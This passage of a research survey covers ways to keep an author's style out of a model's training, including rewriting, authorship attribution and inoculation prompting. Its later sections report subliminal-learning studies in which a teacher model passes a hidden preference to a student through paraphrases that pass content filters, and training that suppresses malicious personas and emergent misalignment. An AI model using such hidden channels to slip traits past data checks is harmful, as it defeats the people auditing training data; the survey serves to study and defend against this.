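| Originals | 15.9 | 4.2 |
| Paraphrases | 25.7 | 17.7 |
| Descriptions of how the subjects relate to one another | not tested | 53.5 |
| Questions and answers, or requests and facts | 47.9 | 81.8 |
| Active Reading | 66.3 | not tested |

The columns come from different tests and aren't comparable, but paraphrases did poorly in both. Lin and colleagues generated about 4 billion words of text with each of their rewriting methods. Adding more paraphrases stopped helping early, probably because there are only so many ways to reword one document. Questions and answers helped more but also levelled off, while Active Reading was still improving at 4 billion words. The model trained with Active Reading did about as well as the original model did when given the relevant articles.

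Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to variety, since the Active Reading versions of a document shared fewer phrases with one another. Coverage does not explain it, because on a sample of 100 questions, the synthetic questions and answers contained the required fact slightly more often than the Active Reading texts did. The best version of Active Reading had an advantage because its prompt described the kind of test to come, but a version without that hint still scored 63.3%.

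When the researchers added 4 and then 16 times as many documents, recall of the original facts fell substantially. A higher learning rate and much more general text restored it, though they could not fully explain why. They eventually generated a trillion tokens from 6 million Wikipedia articles and trained on them with an equal amount of ordinary text. This raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score on a test of obscure facts from 7.3% to 23.5%, compared with 17.1% for a 405-billion-parameter Llama model.

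Both methods look promising for removing an author's style. Active Reading restates the facts in so many forms that little of the original arrangement can recur in all of them, and lists of facts have hardly any arrangement. But a list organized around named subjects may also lose material that belongs to none of them, such as the builder's method of testing a beam, which is not a fact about Vessey Bridge.

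### Changing the input and keeping the words

Rewriting takes time and computing power, and a company with confidential manuals may not be allowed to send them to an outside model. Pulivarthi, Bhushan and colleagues (2026), in *KItCAT*, get some of the same benefit without a rewriter. Each time a text comes up in training, their method damages a random selection of the tokens that the model sees, but the model still has to predict the original ones:

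$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x}} \sum_{i=1}^{|x|} -\log P(x_i \mid \tilde{x}_{<i};\, \theta)$$

Here $x$ is the original text and $\tilde{x}$ is the damaged version. The model might be given "Vessey irrigation went lemon in" and have to predict "1911". Since the damage is different every time, the model can't rely on one exact sequence of words before the date.

On four collections of documents, Mistral-7B's average accuracy was 17.6% after ordinary training and 27.7% after training with some tokens replaced by random ones. Replacing 15% to 30% of the tokens worked best. On the invented companies, a variant that masks tokens reached 27.6%, about the same as training on ten times as much paraphrased text (27.4%), and used 15% of the computation. Combining masking with paraphrasing raised accuracy further.

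KItCAT improves fact recall but does nothing to keep out the author's style, because the model still has to predict every word the author wrote. The goldfish loss does almost the reverse. It leaves the input intact and drops some of the targets. KItCAT suits an organization that wants a model to learn its manuals cheaply and doesn't mind if the model picks up their style. An organization that also wanted to avoid the style would have to apply KItCAT to rewritten versions of the manuals.

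### Rewriting the web

The largest rewriting projects aim instead to get more use out of ordinary web pages as good new text becomes scarce. *Rephrasing the Web* (Maini, 2024) introduced WRAP, a method that prompts a model to paraphrase pages "like Wikipedia" or as questions and answers. Training on the originals and rewrites together made pretraining on the C4 collection about three times faster. Maini attributes the gain partly to higher quality and partly to a mix of styles closer to that of the tests. Some of the improvement may therefore come from familiarity with the form of a test rather than from knowing more.

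Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, compared many such methods under the same conditions. They trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on half rewritten and half original text, and averaged scores over 12 benchmarks. The best unrewritten collection scored 13.8. Wikipedia-style paraphrases scored 13.1, tutorials 14.3, lists of frequently asked questions 14.5, tables 14.8 and mathematical word problems 15.3. As with the 36 unseen documents, changing the form of a text helped more than paraphrasing it.

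Rewriters with 12 or 27 billion parameters were generally no better than one with 1 billion. Variety in the output mattered more than how closely the rewriter followed instructions. One small model, Qwen 3, followed the instructions for word problems every time, but 115 of its 1,000 outputs began with identical text. SmolLM2 gave complete solutions only 68% of the time, but it never used the same opening more than three times, and its output made better training data. Niklaus and colleagues used SmolLM2 to produce 486 billion tokens in about 14,700 hours of processor time on Nvidia H100 chips. An earlier project with a 70-billion-parameter rewriter needed about 352,000 hours to produce 400 billion tokens.

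Models trained only on rewritten text did worse than those that also saw original web pages. For tutorials, the average score fell from 14.3 to 12.3, mainly because of lower scores on tests of common sense and everyday language. The researchers attribute this to the narrower range of language in rewritten text. Tutorials worked just as well when the other half of the mixture was original pages from a different web collection than the one that had been rewritten. A developer who wants to exclude one author's prose can therefore mix in other people's, but their styles will then influence how the model writes.

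### Lost facts and lost voices

Rewriters tend to shorten the source. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), Wikipedia-style rewrites averaged 708 tokens and source documents 1,243, partly because each rewrite was limited to 1,024 tokens. In *From Data to Device* (2026), on a German-first language model, rewriting reduced 83.9 billion tokens to 73.3 billion. The researchers think their prompt led the rewriter to leave out repetition, colloquial language and material with no educational value.

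In *RePro*, Yu and Xiong (2025) broke 30,000 web texts into key points and checked whether rewritten versions supported, omitted or contradicted each one. They also trained a small model to rewrite texts, rewarding it for higher quality, similar meaning, the same structure and a length no more than 1.25 times the original's. Its versions supported 95% of the key points and omitted up to 92% fewer than those of models that were only prompted to rewrite. They also made better training data. A model with 2.8 billion parameters averaged 35.4 on benchmarks when trained on the original text alone, 34.0 with WRAP-style rewrites added and 36.7 with Yu and Xiong's rewrites added.

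Rewarding a rewriter for keeping the source's structure also preserves part of the author's style. The builder's order of ideas would survive, and the sequence of short commands might too. Letting the rewriter reorganize the passage removes more of the style but makes it more likely to lose a fact. One option is to allow reorganization and then check the result against a separate list of facts. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) uses both rephrasing and changes of format, and rewards its rewriter for being faithful to the source and for producing text that the model in training has yet to learn from.

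Sometimes a text is useful for its voice. A model meant to learn how people talk will learn little from an oral history rewritten as an encyclopedia entry. The prompts in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) specify clear, coherent, well-structured English like Wikipedia's. Using such a prompt on millions of pages replaces many styles with one. But the instruction in one of the prompts that Niklaus and colleagues tested is to improve a page in its original author's voice, so a developer can't assume that a rewritten collection is free of its authors' styles.

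### The rewriter's access to the original

The model isn't trained on the original text, but the rewriter processes all of it and can copy phrases into its output. In the study of 36 documents, the exact target phrases were more than half as frequent in the paraphrases as in the originals, and the prompt for legal opinions deliberately preserved quoted language. A favourite phrase such as "those flatterers" could be copied in the same way, and a model trained on 50 versions might encounter it 50 times. Developers can use deduplication tools to find runs of words that the rewritten text shares with the source, then rewrite those passages.

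A search for shared words will not find everything carried over from the source, because the rewriter may keep the author's examples and comparisons in new words. The rewriter also passes on traits of its own. Rewriting does not settle the question of permission either, because it requires copying the source, and a close retelling of a novel keeps the plot and characters that copyright may protect.

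## What remains of a writer after rewriting

A rewritten text may carry traces of both the original author and the rewriter. Researchers look for the original author's traces with authorship attribution, in which a program compares a text with samples by several known writers and predicts which of them wrote it. The results suggest that rewriting removes much of an author's word choice and rhythm. It often keeps the order of ideas and the choice of examples, and it adds the rewriter's own habits.

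### Recognizing the author

In *The Assistant Erased You*, Malik and Awan (2026) tested authorship attribution on blogs, work emails from the energy company Enron and Reuters news articles, all written before modern generative AI. They had a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, rewrite each text to be clearer and more professional. They used two attribution programs: one that counted short sequences of letters and words, and LUAR, a neural network trained to recognize authors. Both had learned from the authors' original writing.

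| Texts | Authors | Chance | LUAR, before and after | Counting program, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blogs | 50 | 2% | 81.5%, 15.0% | 81.0%, 42.5% |
| Emails | 20 | 5% | 71.3%, 18.8% | 93.8%, 65.1% |
| News | 25 | 4% | 71.0%, 70.0% | 91.0%, 81.0% |

Each journalist covered a fixed subject, so LUAR could recognize them by topic. The news result therefore doesn't mean that their style survived. When Malik and Awan used only function words such as "the" and "of", which depend much less on topic, accuracy fell substantially on news too.

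Light editing had a much smaller effect. An ordinary grammar corrector lowered LUAR's score on the blogs by 15 points, compared with 66.5 for full rewriting. Even when asked to preserve the author's voice, the model removed most of what LUAR relied on.

A model trained on an author's complete works would learn from many rewritten texts, so faint traces of the author might add up. With 20 bloggers, LUAR identified every author from eight original posts each. With rewritten posts, its accuracy levelled off near 50% however many it was given. That is ten times the rate of chance, so something consistent survived for about half of the bloggers, whether style or favourite topics. Malik and Awan conclude that pooling posts does not recover the lost identity, but this is true only for the other half.

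Telling the rewriter which habits to remove hides an author better than asking for a paraphrase. Khan, He and colleagues (2026), in *I Am No One*, had Llama 3.2 3B describe each author's sentence length, vocabulary, tone and punctuation from five samples, then rewrite that author's texts to suppress those traits. They measured recognition by F1, which penalizes both missed and mistaken identifications and reaches 100 when there are none. For ten bloggers, F1 fell from 66.5 to 36.6 after plain paraphrasing and to 26.0 after the targeted rewriting. A general instruction to write neutrally lowered it to 24.1 but lost more of the informative words. The choice of rewriter also mattered, since another small model given the same descriptions left the score at 49.5.

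These classifiers were also trained on original prose. When Khan and colleagues retrained one on rewritten restaurant and shop reviews, it scored about 35, up from 21. The higher score is more relevant here because a language model trained on rewritten text also learns directly from whatever the rewriter left in.

### What a paraphrase leaves in place

In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected answers to the same prompts from five chatbots, all since superseded, and trained a classifier to tell which chatbot had written each answer. It was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. They then had GPT-4o mini rewrite the answers and trained new classifiers on the rewritten text. Accuracy was 91.4% after paraphrasing, 91.8% after translation into Chinese, and 58.1% after summarizing each answer in one paragraph.

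Word choice alone identified the chatbots with 88.9% accuracy, even with punctuation and formatting removed and the words in random order. But paraphrasing and translation replace many of those words and barely lower accuracy, so other features must identify the chatbots too. Sun and colleagues point to differences in content. ChatGPT tended to explain at length and give background, while Claude kept to the main points. Formatting probably helped as well, since a classifier that saw only headings, lists and similar marks reached 73.1%. A paraphrase can preserve both the amount of detail and the lists, while a one-paragraph summary loses most of both.

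Human authors can also remain recognizable in another language. *Authorship identification under domain shift* (Wang, 2023), a survey of the field, describes a study of translated literature that used Burrows's Delta, a method based on how often a text uses the most common words. The method usually identified the original author but failed to identify the translator. In another study, a program learned to recognize six nineteenth-century authors from English texts, then identified them with 88% accuracy from machine translations of Spanish texts into English. Word counts reflect subject matter as well as style, so some of that accuracy must come from content.

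The clearest evidence that arrangement can identify a writer comes from fiction. *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran et al., 2026) compared 10,272 published short stories with stories that five language models wrote from the same premises. Another model recorded features of each story, such as how often the plot jumps in time and how openly the narrator states the theme. A classifier that used only these narrative features, and none of style, separated human from machine stories with an F1 of 93.2. It did about as well (93.9) on stories that had been edited for style. The machine stories had over-explained themes and tidy, single plots, and GPT-5.4 often used gossip to advance events. Identifying the source as human or as a specific one of the five models was harder, with an F1 of 68.4 without style features and 77.3 with them. The study treated all the human authors as one group, so it does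 not show how well narrative features would identify a particular author.

A rewriter that works one sentence at a time can hardly change any of this. It might turn the bridge-builder's passage into "Pay attention. Vessey Bridge opened in 1911 and leans by a hand. Do you need to know if a beam is sound? Do not rely on sight, which misleads." Almost every word is different, but the passage still opens with a command, and a question and a warning against relying on sight still come before the method. Because the rewriter handles each sentence separately, it cannot move the method to the front, merge two points or cut extra examples. Each point also stays about as long as it was, which preserves the builder's emphasis.

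*A Ship of Theseus* (Tripto, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2023) compared both types of rewriter. A classifier had to attribute each text to one of six language models or to a human. Its F1 was 77 on the original texts and 55 after Pegasus, an older model, had reworded them sentence by sentence. It fell to 38 after Dipper, which rewords whole passages and can reorder them, and to 33 after ChatGPT. Even after three rounds of Pegasus, F1 was 47, higher than after one round of ChatGPT. Pegasus may also have changed fewer words in each sentence, so the order of ideas may not explain the whole difference.

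### A preference hidden in faithful paraphrases

The rewriter's habits pass to any model that trains on its output. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of a Qwen model, one on answers by Llama and one on answers by Gemma, and a classifier could tell which copy had written an answer 98.9% of the time. Readers could notice many of these habits, such as favourite phrases, but a rewriter can also pass on traits that nobody can see in the text.

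Researchers call this subliminal learning. Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they told a model that it loved owls, had it generate sequences of numbers and trained a second copy of the model on them. The second copy then named owls as its favourite animal far more often. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, asked whether ordinary paraphrases could do the same:

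1. They collected 1,000 sentences that had nothing to do with animals, for example about how microscopes magnify objects.
2. They told a "teacher", OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano, that it loved dolphins and thought about them all the time. It then paraphrased each sentence 15 or 16 times, with strict instructions to preserve the meaning.
3. Another model scored each paraphrase for fidelity from 0 to 1, and the researchers discarded any that scored 0.95 or less. They also removed any that mentioned the animal or related words. A second judge later rejected only about 2% of the paraphrases that had passed.
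4. They fine-tuned a "student", a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano, on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases.
5. They asked the student 50 questions about its favourite animal, 200 times each, and compared its answers with those of a student whose teacher had no favourite.

The dolphin-lover's student chose dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than the comparison student, and the eagle-lover's student chose eagles 11.1 points more often. The researchers then had the teachers paraphrase sentences that insulted their favourite animal, such as one calling dolphins "vicious bullies". The students still shifted towards dolphins by 18.1 points and towards eagles by 12.8. A neutral teacher's paraphrases of the same insults produced no significant change, so frequent mention of the animals does not explain the shift. Softened insults are also an unlikely cause, since the second judge and a manual check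 found them in fewer than 0.5% of the paraphrases.

Only two of the five animals had a strong effect. The shift was 2.6 points for elephants and 2.1 for wolves, and the 3.6 points for owls could have been chance. Gisler and colleagues tested the insults only with dolphins and eagles, and no people rated the paraphrases for fidelity. The teacher and student were also always the same model. Even so, the dolphin result is hard to explain by content. The paraphrases had the same content as the original sentences, so the preference must have passed mainly through the choice of words.

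### How a single vector could carry it

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation. While a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A steering vector is a fixed list that, when added to the activations, pushes the model's behaviour in some direction. Blank and colleagues measured the average effect of a stated preference on the teacher and the average effect of fine-tuning on the student:

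$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h(s_{\text{trait}}, x) - h(s_{\text{neutral}}, x)\big]$$

$$v_{\text{student}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h_{\text{student}}(s_{\text{neutral}}, x) - h(s_{\text{neutral}}, x)\big]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $s_{\text{trait}}$ is an instruction such as "You love cats", $s_{\text{neutral}}$ is a neutral instruction, $h$ gives the original model's activations and $h_{\text{student}}$ gives the student's. During training, the student's vector came to point in much the same direction as the teacher's.

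Blank and colleagues showed through interventions that the vectors cause the effect. When they removed the teacher's vector while it generated data, its students acquired almost none of the preference. When they gave a teacher the vector but no instruction, its students still acquired the preference. Undoing the student's change along its own vector removed more than half of the new behaviour. Most of these tests used number sequences, but they found the same pattern with paraphrases.

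An invented example shows how a harmless paraphrase could carry the vector. Suppose that a love of dolphins adds a vector that makes the word "dolphin" more likely and, by an accident of this model's weights, also makes "greatly" slightly more likely than "significantly". A filter that removes mentions of dolphins would leave "greatly" in the text. A student with the same starting weights can match the teacher's word choice by learning the same vector, which also gives it the love of dolphins. In a different model, the change that favours "greatly" would probably be unrelated to dolphins, which would explain why subliminal learning generally fails between different models.

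The account also predicts which preferences will spread. Across 16 animals, the student tended not to pick up a preference for those whose vector had little effect on the original model's answers. But Blank and colleagues found subliminal learning only when they trained low-rank adapters, not when they fine-tuned all the weights. Their evidence comes from small open models, so it does not directly show what happened inside GPT-4.1 nano.

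Checking a student only for the rewriter's known preference may not be enough. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, gave teachers favourite colours, animals and cities, and measured how much training raised the probability of every possible answer. In 75.3% of cases, some other answer gained more than the teacher's favourite. For example, a teacher whose favourite colour was emerald raised the probability of green more than that of emerald. Zhao and Zhong also used teachers and students that started from the same weights. A developer can probably avoid most hidden transfer by choosing a rewriter from a different model family, but the recognizable habits that Sun and colleagues studied passed easily from Llama and Gemma to Qwen.

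### One style for another

A rewriter also changes style in ways much more visible than a slight preference for one synonym. *Voice Under Revision* (Van Nuenen, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro by having them improve 300 personal stories, and measured 13 features of style. Each feature changed in the same direction under all three models. On average, contractions fell by 31%, commas rose by 67%, and the share of stories with at least one dash went from 26% to 72%. For instance, "We'd been friends since year 9" became "We had been friends since Year 9". Asking the models only to "rewrite" the stories had much the same effect, and asking them to preserve the author's voice made the changes about a third smaller.

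The stories also became more like one another. Using style alone, van Nuenen could match 14.3% of GPT-5.4's versions to their originals, 1.7% of Claude's and 1.0% of Gemini's, where chance was 0.3%. Some of the changes went beyond style. The narrators gave fewer reasons with words like "because" and more often looked back on events from a distance, so a reader would learn less about why they acted as they did. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, a 2025 study, found that classifiers more often judged writers to be older and to have stronger moral concerns after GPT-3.5 had rewritten their texts.

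Tripto and colleagues had a classifier guess the source of news articles that ChatGPT had paraphrased, then scored the same guesses in two ways. The F1 was 26 with the original source as the correct answer and 65 with ChatGPT as the correct answer. By that measure, a single paraphrase replaced most of one style with another. Rewriting replaces less of a text's arrangement, which a rewriter changes only if it can see the whole text and is allowed to reorganize it. None of these experiments trained a model on one author's rewritten works and then asked it to imitate the author. Such a model would probably write more like the rewriter by default and imitate the author's sentences poorly, though it might still plan a chapter as the author would.

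A developer can also choose which style replaces the author's. In *Reducing Authorship Attribution Risk in Student Texts Through Style-Conditioned Rewriting*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) wanted to share students' forum posts without revealing who wrote them. They reduced each post to a list of points and a template of its structure, then had a model rewrite it in the style of similar posts. They made sure that no student's posts influenced more than one draft. The new posts were harder to trace than the originals but could still be traced more often than by chance. On the university's own forum, rewriting without the similar posts hid the writers' identities better, but the results sounded less like students. Removing the students' style also removed information about how confused they were, which they show largely through tone. Programs trained on posts rebuilt from the list of points alone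 became clearly worse at judging confusion but only slightly worse at naming the subject.

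## Confining style to a prompt or to separate weights during training

Rewriting a text before training removes its style but may also remove useful information. Other methods train on the original text and try to tie its style to an instruction that developers use only in training, or to added weights or neurons that they discard afterwards. Most of the experiments come from AI safety researchers, who want models to learn a task from examples without also learning the bad behaviour in them. Several experiments used styles, such as capital letters or poetic prose, as test cases.

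### Asking for the unwanted trait

Two research groups proposed inoculation prompting in October 2025. During fine-tuning, the developer starts each example with an instruction that asks for the trait the model should not pick up. After training, the developer leaves the instruction out. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) reports that Anthropic has used the method to limit misbehaviour when training Claude Opus 4.6.

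In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) tested the method on worked answers to short mathematics problems. The problems were in English, but a model wrote the answers in Spanish, entirely in capitals. Ordinary fine-tuning on these answers teaches a model both habits. To teach only the capitals, the researchers put "You always respond in Spanish" before every training example.

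The training loss shows why this might work. With an instruction $c$ in front of the question $x$, the loss on an answer $y$ is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log P(y \mid c, x;\, \theta)$$

A model gives each possible next token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. If the right token has probability $p$, training pushes its score up in proportion to $1 - p$. Suppose the training data answers English questions in Spanish and in capital letters. To use invented numbers, the model might initially start its answer in Spanish 0.1% of the time by default and 98% of the time when told to use Spanish. The instruction would then reduce the initial push towards Spanish from 0.999 to 0.02, making it about 50 times weaker. Because the instruction doesn't mention capitals, it wouldn't weaken the push towards them.

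Tan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B in this way and then tested it on unrelated requests, replacing the training instruction with one of two ordinary ones. The table gives the share of answers that showed one trait without the other.

| Instruction during training | Capitalized English: "helpful assistant" | Capitalized English: also told to be concise | Uncapitalized Spanish: "helpful assistant" | Uncapitalized Spanish: also told to be concise |
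|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 1% | 2% | 3% | 0% |
| Asks for Spanish | 35% | 75% | 4% | 0% |
| Asks for capitals | 0% | 0% | 100% | 96% |

No training example contained capitalized English, so the model had separated two traits that had always appeared together. The separation was much cleaner when the instruction asked for capitals than when it asked for Spanish. Adding two words to the test instruction more than doubled the share of capitalized English. In the larger GPT-4.1, asking for Spanish during training almost eliminated Spanish answers but also made the model use capitals less often, which the researchers could not explain.

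The instruction has to make the trait more likely before training starts. Tan and colleagues showed this by first teaching a model that an assistant called Alice speaks German. The instruction "You are Alice" then inoculated that model against German, but it had no effect on a model that had never learned about Alice. Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, trained a model on malicious answers preceded by irrelevant instructions. The model showed 95% as much malice as ordinary training produced when the instructions were neutral, and 97% as much when they were random sentences.

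This requirement can be hard to meet for a single writer's style. A model can probably produce passable Hemingway on request, so an instruction to write like Hemingway would account for much of the style before training. But the model was not previously trained on the bridge-builder's writing, so the developer would have to describe its commands, fragments and doubled words, and the model would probably still learn any habit that the description missed.

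Inoculation can also block subliminal learning. When Tan and colleagues repeated the owl experiment, GPT-4.1 named the owl as its favourite animal about 10% of the time before training on the number sequences and 25% afterwards. Instructions that mentioned owls during training prevented the increase, even when the instruction was to hate them. An instruction to love birds did not prevent it. A developer might be able to block a rewriter's hidden preference this way, but would have to know quite exactly what it was.

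### Poetic prose and confident answers

Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, ran the closest test of removing a literary style. They built answers in poetic prose that also stated how confident the assistant was. For example, the answer to "Multiply 5 and 6" described the numbers meeting "in one clean, copper-bright clasp" before giving 30 and declaring it certain. They wanted the model to keep the statements of confidence and lose the poetry. In a second test, they wanted the model to answer in French without the capital letters that came with it in training.

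They also changed the method. If every example follows the same instruction, the model never sees how it should answer without it. Their version, stratified inoculation prompting, needs a few clean examples that have the wanted trait and lack the unwanted one. In these tests, 5% of the examples were clean, and the researchers repeated them until they filled a quarter of the training. The clean examples followed a variety of instructions, some neutral, some irrelevant and some forbidding the unwanted style. All the others followed the usual inoculation prompt. Scores run from 0 to 100:

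| Training | Poetic style (unwanted) | Stated confidence (wanted) | Capitals (unwanted) | French (wanted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1 | 5.0 | 4.9 | 1.2 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 67.4 | 83.4 | 83.0 | 32.0 |
| Inoculation prompting | 16.4 | 67.9 | 11.5 | 52.9 |
| Stratified inoculation | 11.4 | 81.0 | 4.7 | 71.2 |
| Clean examples only | 19.6 | 85.0 | 4.6 | 67.1 |

Plain inoculation removed most of the poetry but also some of the stated confidence. The stratified version recovered nearly all of that confidence and made the result less fragile. Across six kinds of instruction that did not ask for capitals, the average score for capitals was 31.1 after plain inoculation and 5.2 after the stratified version.

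For a book in one author's style, a rewriter could supply the clean examples by rewording one passage in twenty. The rewording would have to be thorough, because Dymkiewicz and colleagues found that unwanted traits in the clean set did much more damage than clean examples mixed in with the rest. The poetry test was also easy, because the statement of confidence was a separate line that the researchers kept word for word, whereas a writer's facts and style usually occupy the same sentences. When traits are more closely linked, suppressing one may suppress the other. Dymkiewicz and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which inoculating a model against playfulness also stopped it from learning empathy.

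### New words and source tags

If a trait is inoculated with an English instruction, a user can bring it back by asking for it. Africa and Holmes replaced the instruction with a new token that users cannot type. They used about a thousand pairs of answers, each pair responding to the same request, with the unwanted trait in only one of the two answers. They kept the model's weights fixed and trained only the vectors that represent the token, until the model could use it as a name for the trait. They then fine-tuned the model with the token as the whole instruction, mixed in clean examples, and deleted the token before testing.

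The main tests used reckless advice, for instance about extreme sports. Training on such advice can also make a model harmful on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. The desired trait was including historical background. When users typed the English instruction, 12% to 32% of answers were harmful after stratified inoculation, compared with at most 8% after training with the new token.

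The wanted trait, giving historical background, did not always survive. Qwen and Google's Gemma showed it at least about as often as after stratified inoculation, but OLMo showed it in only 15% to 49% of answers, compared with about 50% after stratified inoculation. OLMo lost nothing when the researchers used a new token without first teaching it a meaning, so the learned word must have absorbed part of the wanted trait. They tried to prevent this by including historical background in both answers of every pair, but the models then kept less of it. A learned word for an author's style could similarly absorb part of the subject if the author's manner and subject always appear together.

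In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) taught a model the meaning of a new token before fine-tuning, using 300 million tokens of invented documents. The documents described AI systems that behave badly in a "quarantine" mode and normally outside it. They then fine-tuned the 120-billion-parameter model on risky advice, marking every example with the token. When prompted without the token, the model gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% after ordinary training. Plain inoculation prompting still did better, and the method did not work consistently on a smaller model.

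In this experiment, the risky advice was written in German, in capitals, in Shakespearean English or in poetic prose, and the researchers wanted the model to keep the style. It did, to varying degrees, even without the token. Putting a marker in front of a text therefore does not confine everything the model learns from it. Which parts it confines depends largely on what the marker means to the model, so a developer who wants to confine an author's style needs a marker that means that style and little else.

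Source tags in pretraining are an older form of the same idea. CTRL, a model that Nitish Keskar and colleagues released in 2019, learned from texts that began with a code for their source or subject. Tomasz Korbak and colleagues later tagged pretraining documents as good or bad. In terms of the mixture of authors' styles described earlier, a tag $c$ changes the shares:

$$p(y \mid c) = \sum_{\phi} w_\phi(c)\, p_\phi(y)$$

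The builder's share $w_\phi(c)$ is close to 1 with the builder's tag and can stay near zero without it. A tag has no meaning at first, so it doesn't initially make the style less surprising. In pretraining, a model can learn what each tag means by comparing many sources. In fine-tuning on a single author, it can't make this comparison unless the developer mixes in text by other people.

### Facts learned under a marker

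Nearly all this evidence concerns traits, meaning habits that appear in every example, whereas a fact may appear in only one or two. A model may still learn facts under inoculation. An instruction to write like a blunt bridge-builder makes "crooked, crooked" less surprising but does not change how surprising "1911" is, so training should still teach the date.

The model may learn to produce the date only after the instruction. Maxime Riché and Niels Warncke argued in 2026 that training with a fixed prompt can make any trait depend on that prompt, including wanted traits. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) deliberately makes knowledge depend on a marker by training a model to answer hazardous questions when a special token is present and to refuse when it is absent. The model keeps the knowledge but does not reveal it by default. This differs from learning a manual under a style instruction because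 the model is explicitly trained to refuse, but it shows that a marker can control access to knowledge as well as to style.

None of these studies taught a model new facts under an inoculation prompt and then tested its recall without the prompt. The evidence on skills is somewhat better. O'Brien and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to reward a model both for giving risky advice and for following precise formatting rules. Its ability to follow the rules improved about equally with and without the token.

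### Changing activations during training

Instead of a prompt, a developer can act directly on the model's activations. Suppose that a direction $v$ of length 1 in the activations $h$ represents the unwanted style. Two methods use it in opposite ways:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v \qquad\qquad \tilde{h} = h + \epsilon v$$

Concept ablation fine-tuning (left) removes the direction throughout fine-tuning, so the model has to learn the task without using it. In practice, it may remove several directions at once. Preventative steering (right) adds a steering vector for the unwanted trait, with strength $\epsilon$, only during training. The vector is usually the average activation on answers with the trait minus the average on answers without it.

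Adding $v$ during training pushes a model towards a style in order to prevent it from learning the style. Grant and colleagues investigated this by measuring the training signal along $v$, mainly with a malicious "evil" persona. The signal strengthened the trait in ordinary training, but adding the vector reversed the signal so that it weakened the trait. One possible explanation is that the vector makes the model overdo the trait, so training adjusts the weights to compensate, and this adjustment remains after the vector is removed. The measurements fit this explanation, since vector strengths that protected against the trait could raise the training loss, whereas inoculation prompts lowered it. However, the reversal cannot be the whole explanation, because removing it weakened the protection without eliminating it.

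Steering can also reduce a trait that a model already has. Grant and colleagues first trained a model to be malicious and then continued training it on malicious data. Steering left the model 61 points less malicious, on a 100-point scale, than it was after the same training without protection. Inoculation prompting reduced the score by only 0.7 points.

Steering and inoculation prompting also suppressed a harmless habit that the researchers wanted to keep, which was writing in capitals. When they wrote the malicious answers in capitals, ordinary training produced a malice score of 91.9 and 99.4% capitals. Steering reduced these to 37.5 and 50.8%, and inoculation prompting to 31.5 and 54.8%. Stronger settings stopped nearly all the malice but blocked the capitals too. Grant and colleagues measured the same reversal of the training signal when pirate speech or capitals were the unwanted trait,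 so steering is not limited to malice. However, it requires a direction that represents the style and little else, which will be harder to find for one novelist's style than for pirate speech.

### An adapter to absorb the style

Zhang and Wu suggested, after their PubMed experiment, training a small adapter to absorb a style and then subtracting it. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, tested something close to this:

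1. Train a low-rank adapter on texts that show only the unwanted trait.
2. Freeze it and attach it to the model, so that the model already shows the trait.
3. Train a second adapter on the real data, which show both wanted and unwanted traits.
4. Discard the first adapter and keep the second.

Since the first adapter already accounts for the unwanted trait, training puts less pressure on the second to learn it. The model doesn't need to be able to produce the trait on request, so this could work for a writer absent from its earlier training data.

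In one test, the training answers were in French, written in a cipher that shifted each letter by an amount that depended on its position in the word. Inoculation prompting failed to stop the model from learning the cipher because the model could not write in it when asked. With the adapters, the model learned to answer in ordinary French without reliably learning the cipher, although its training data contained no readable French. It presumably knew French already and learned only the habit of using it.

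The first adapter, which learns the style, worked about as well when trained on unrelated texts as when trained on the same questions as the real data. For the bridge-builder, a developer might train this adapter on letters about gardening and then use it while training on the bridge manuals. That would keep facts about bridges out of the adapter, which the developer later throws away.

Across nine tests, the basic adapter suppressed unwanted traits strongly but kept less of the wanted ones than inoculation prompting or preventative steering did. Variants that let the model turn the first adapter down kept more of both the wanted and the unwanted traits. Concept ablation did worse on average than the adapters, though the margins of error were wide. When Africa and Holmes tested the basic adapter on sports advice, it eliminated the historical background that the model was supposed to keep.

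### Memorization sinks

For wording, a related method sets aside neurons, the individual units within a layer. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, wanted a model to learn from repeated passages and lose the ability to recite them. Their method has these steps:

1. In each layer, make 70% of the neurons shared, and put the other 30% in a pool of "sink" neurons.
2. Give every training sequence an identifier, the same one each time the sequence appears.
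3. Use the identifier to choose which sinks are active for that sequence, in their main experiment 30% of the pool. The rest output zero.
4. Train the shared neurons and the active sinks with the ordinary loss.
5. After training, switch off all the sinks.

If $a_{\text{shared}}$ and $a_{\text{sink}}$ are the outputs of the two groups, the layer passes on

$$a = \big[\,a_{\text{shared}},\;\; m(\text{ID}) \odot a_{\text{sink}}\,\big]$$

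where $m(\text{ID})$ is a list of ones and zeros that multiplies the sinks' outputs one by one, and is all zeros after training.

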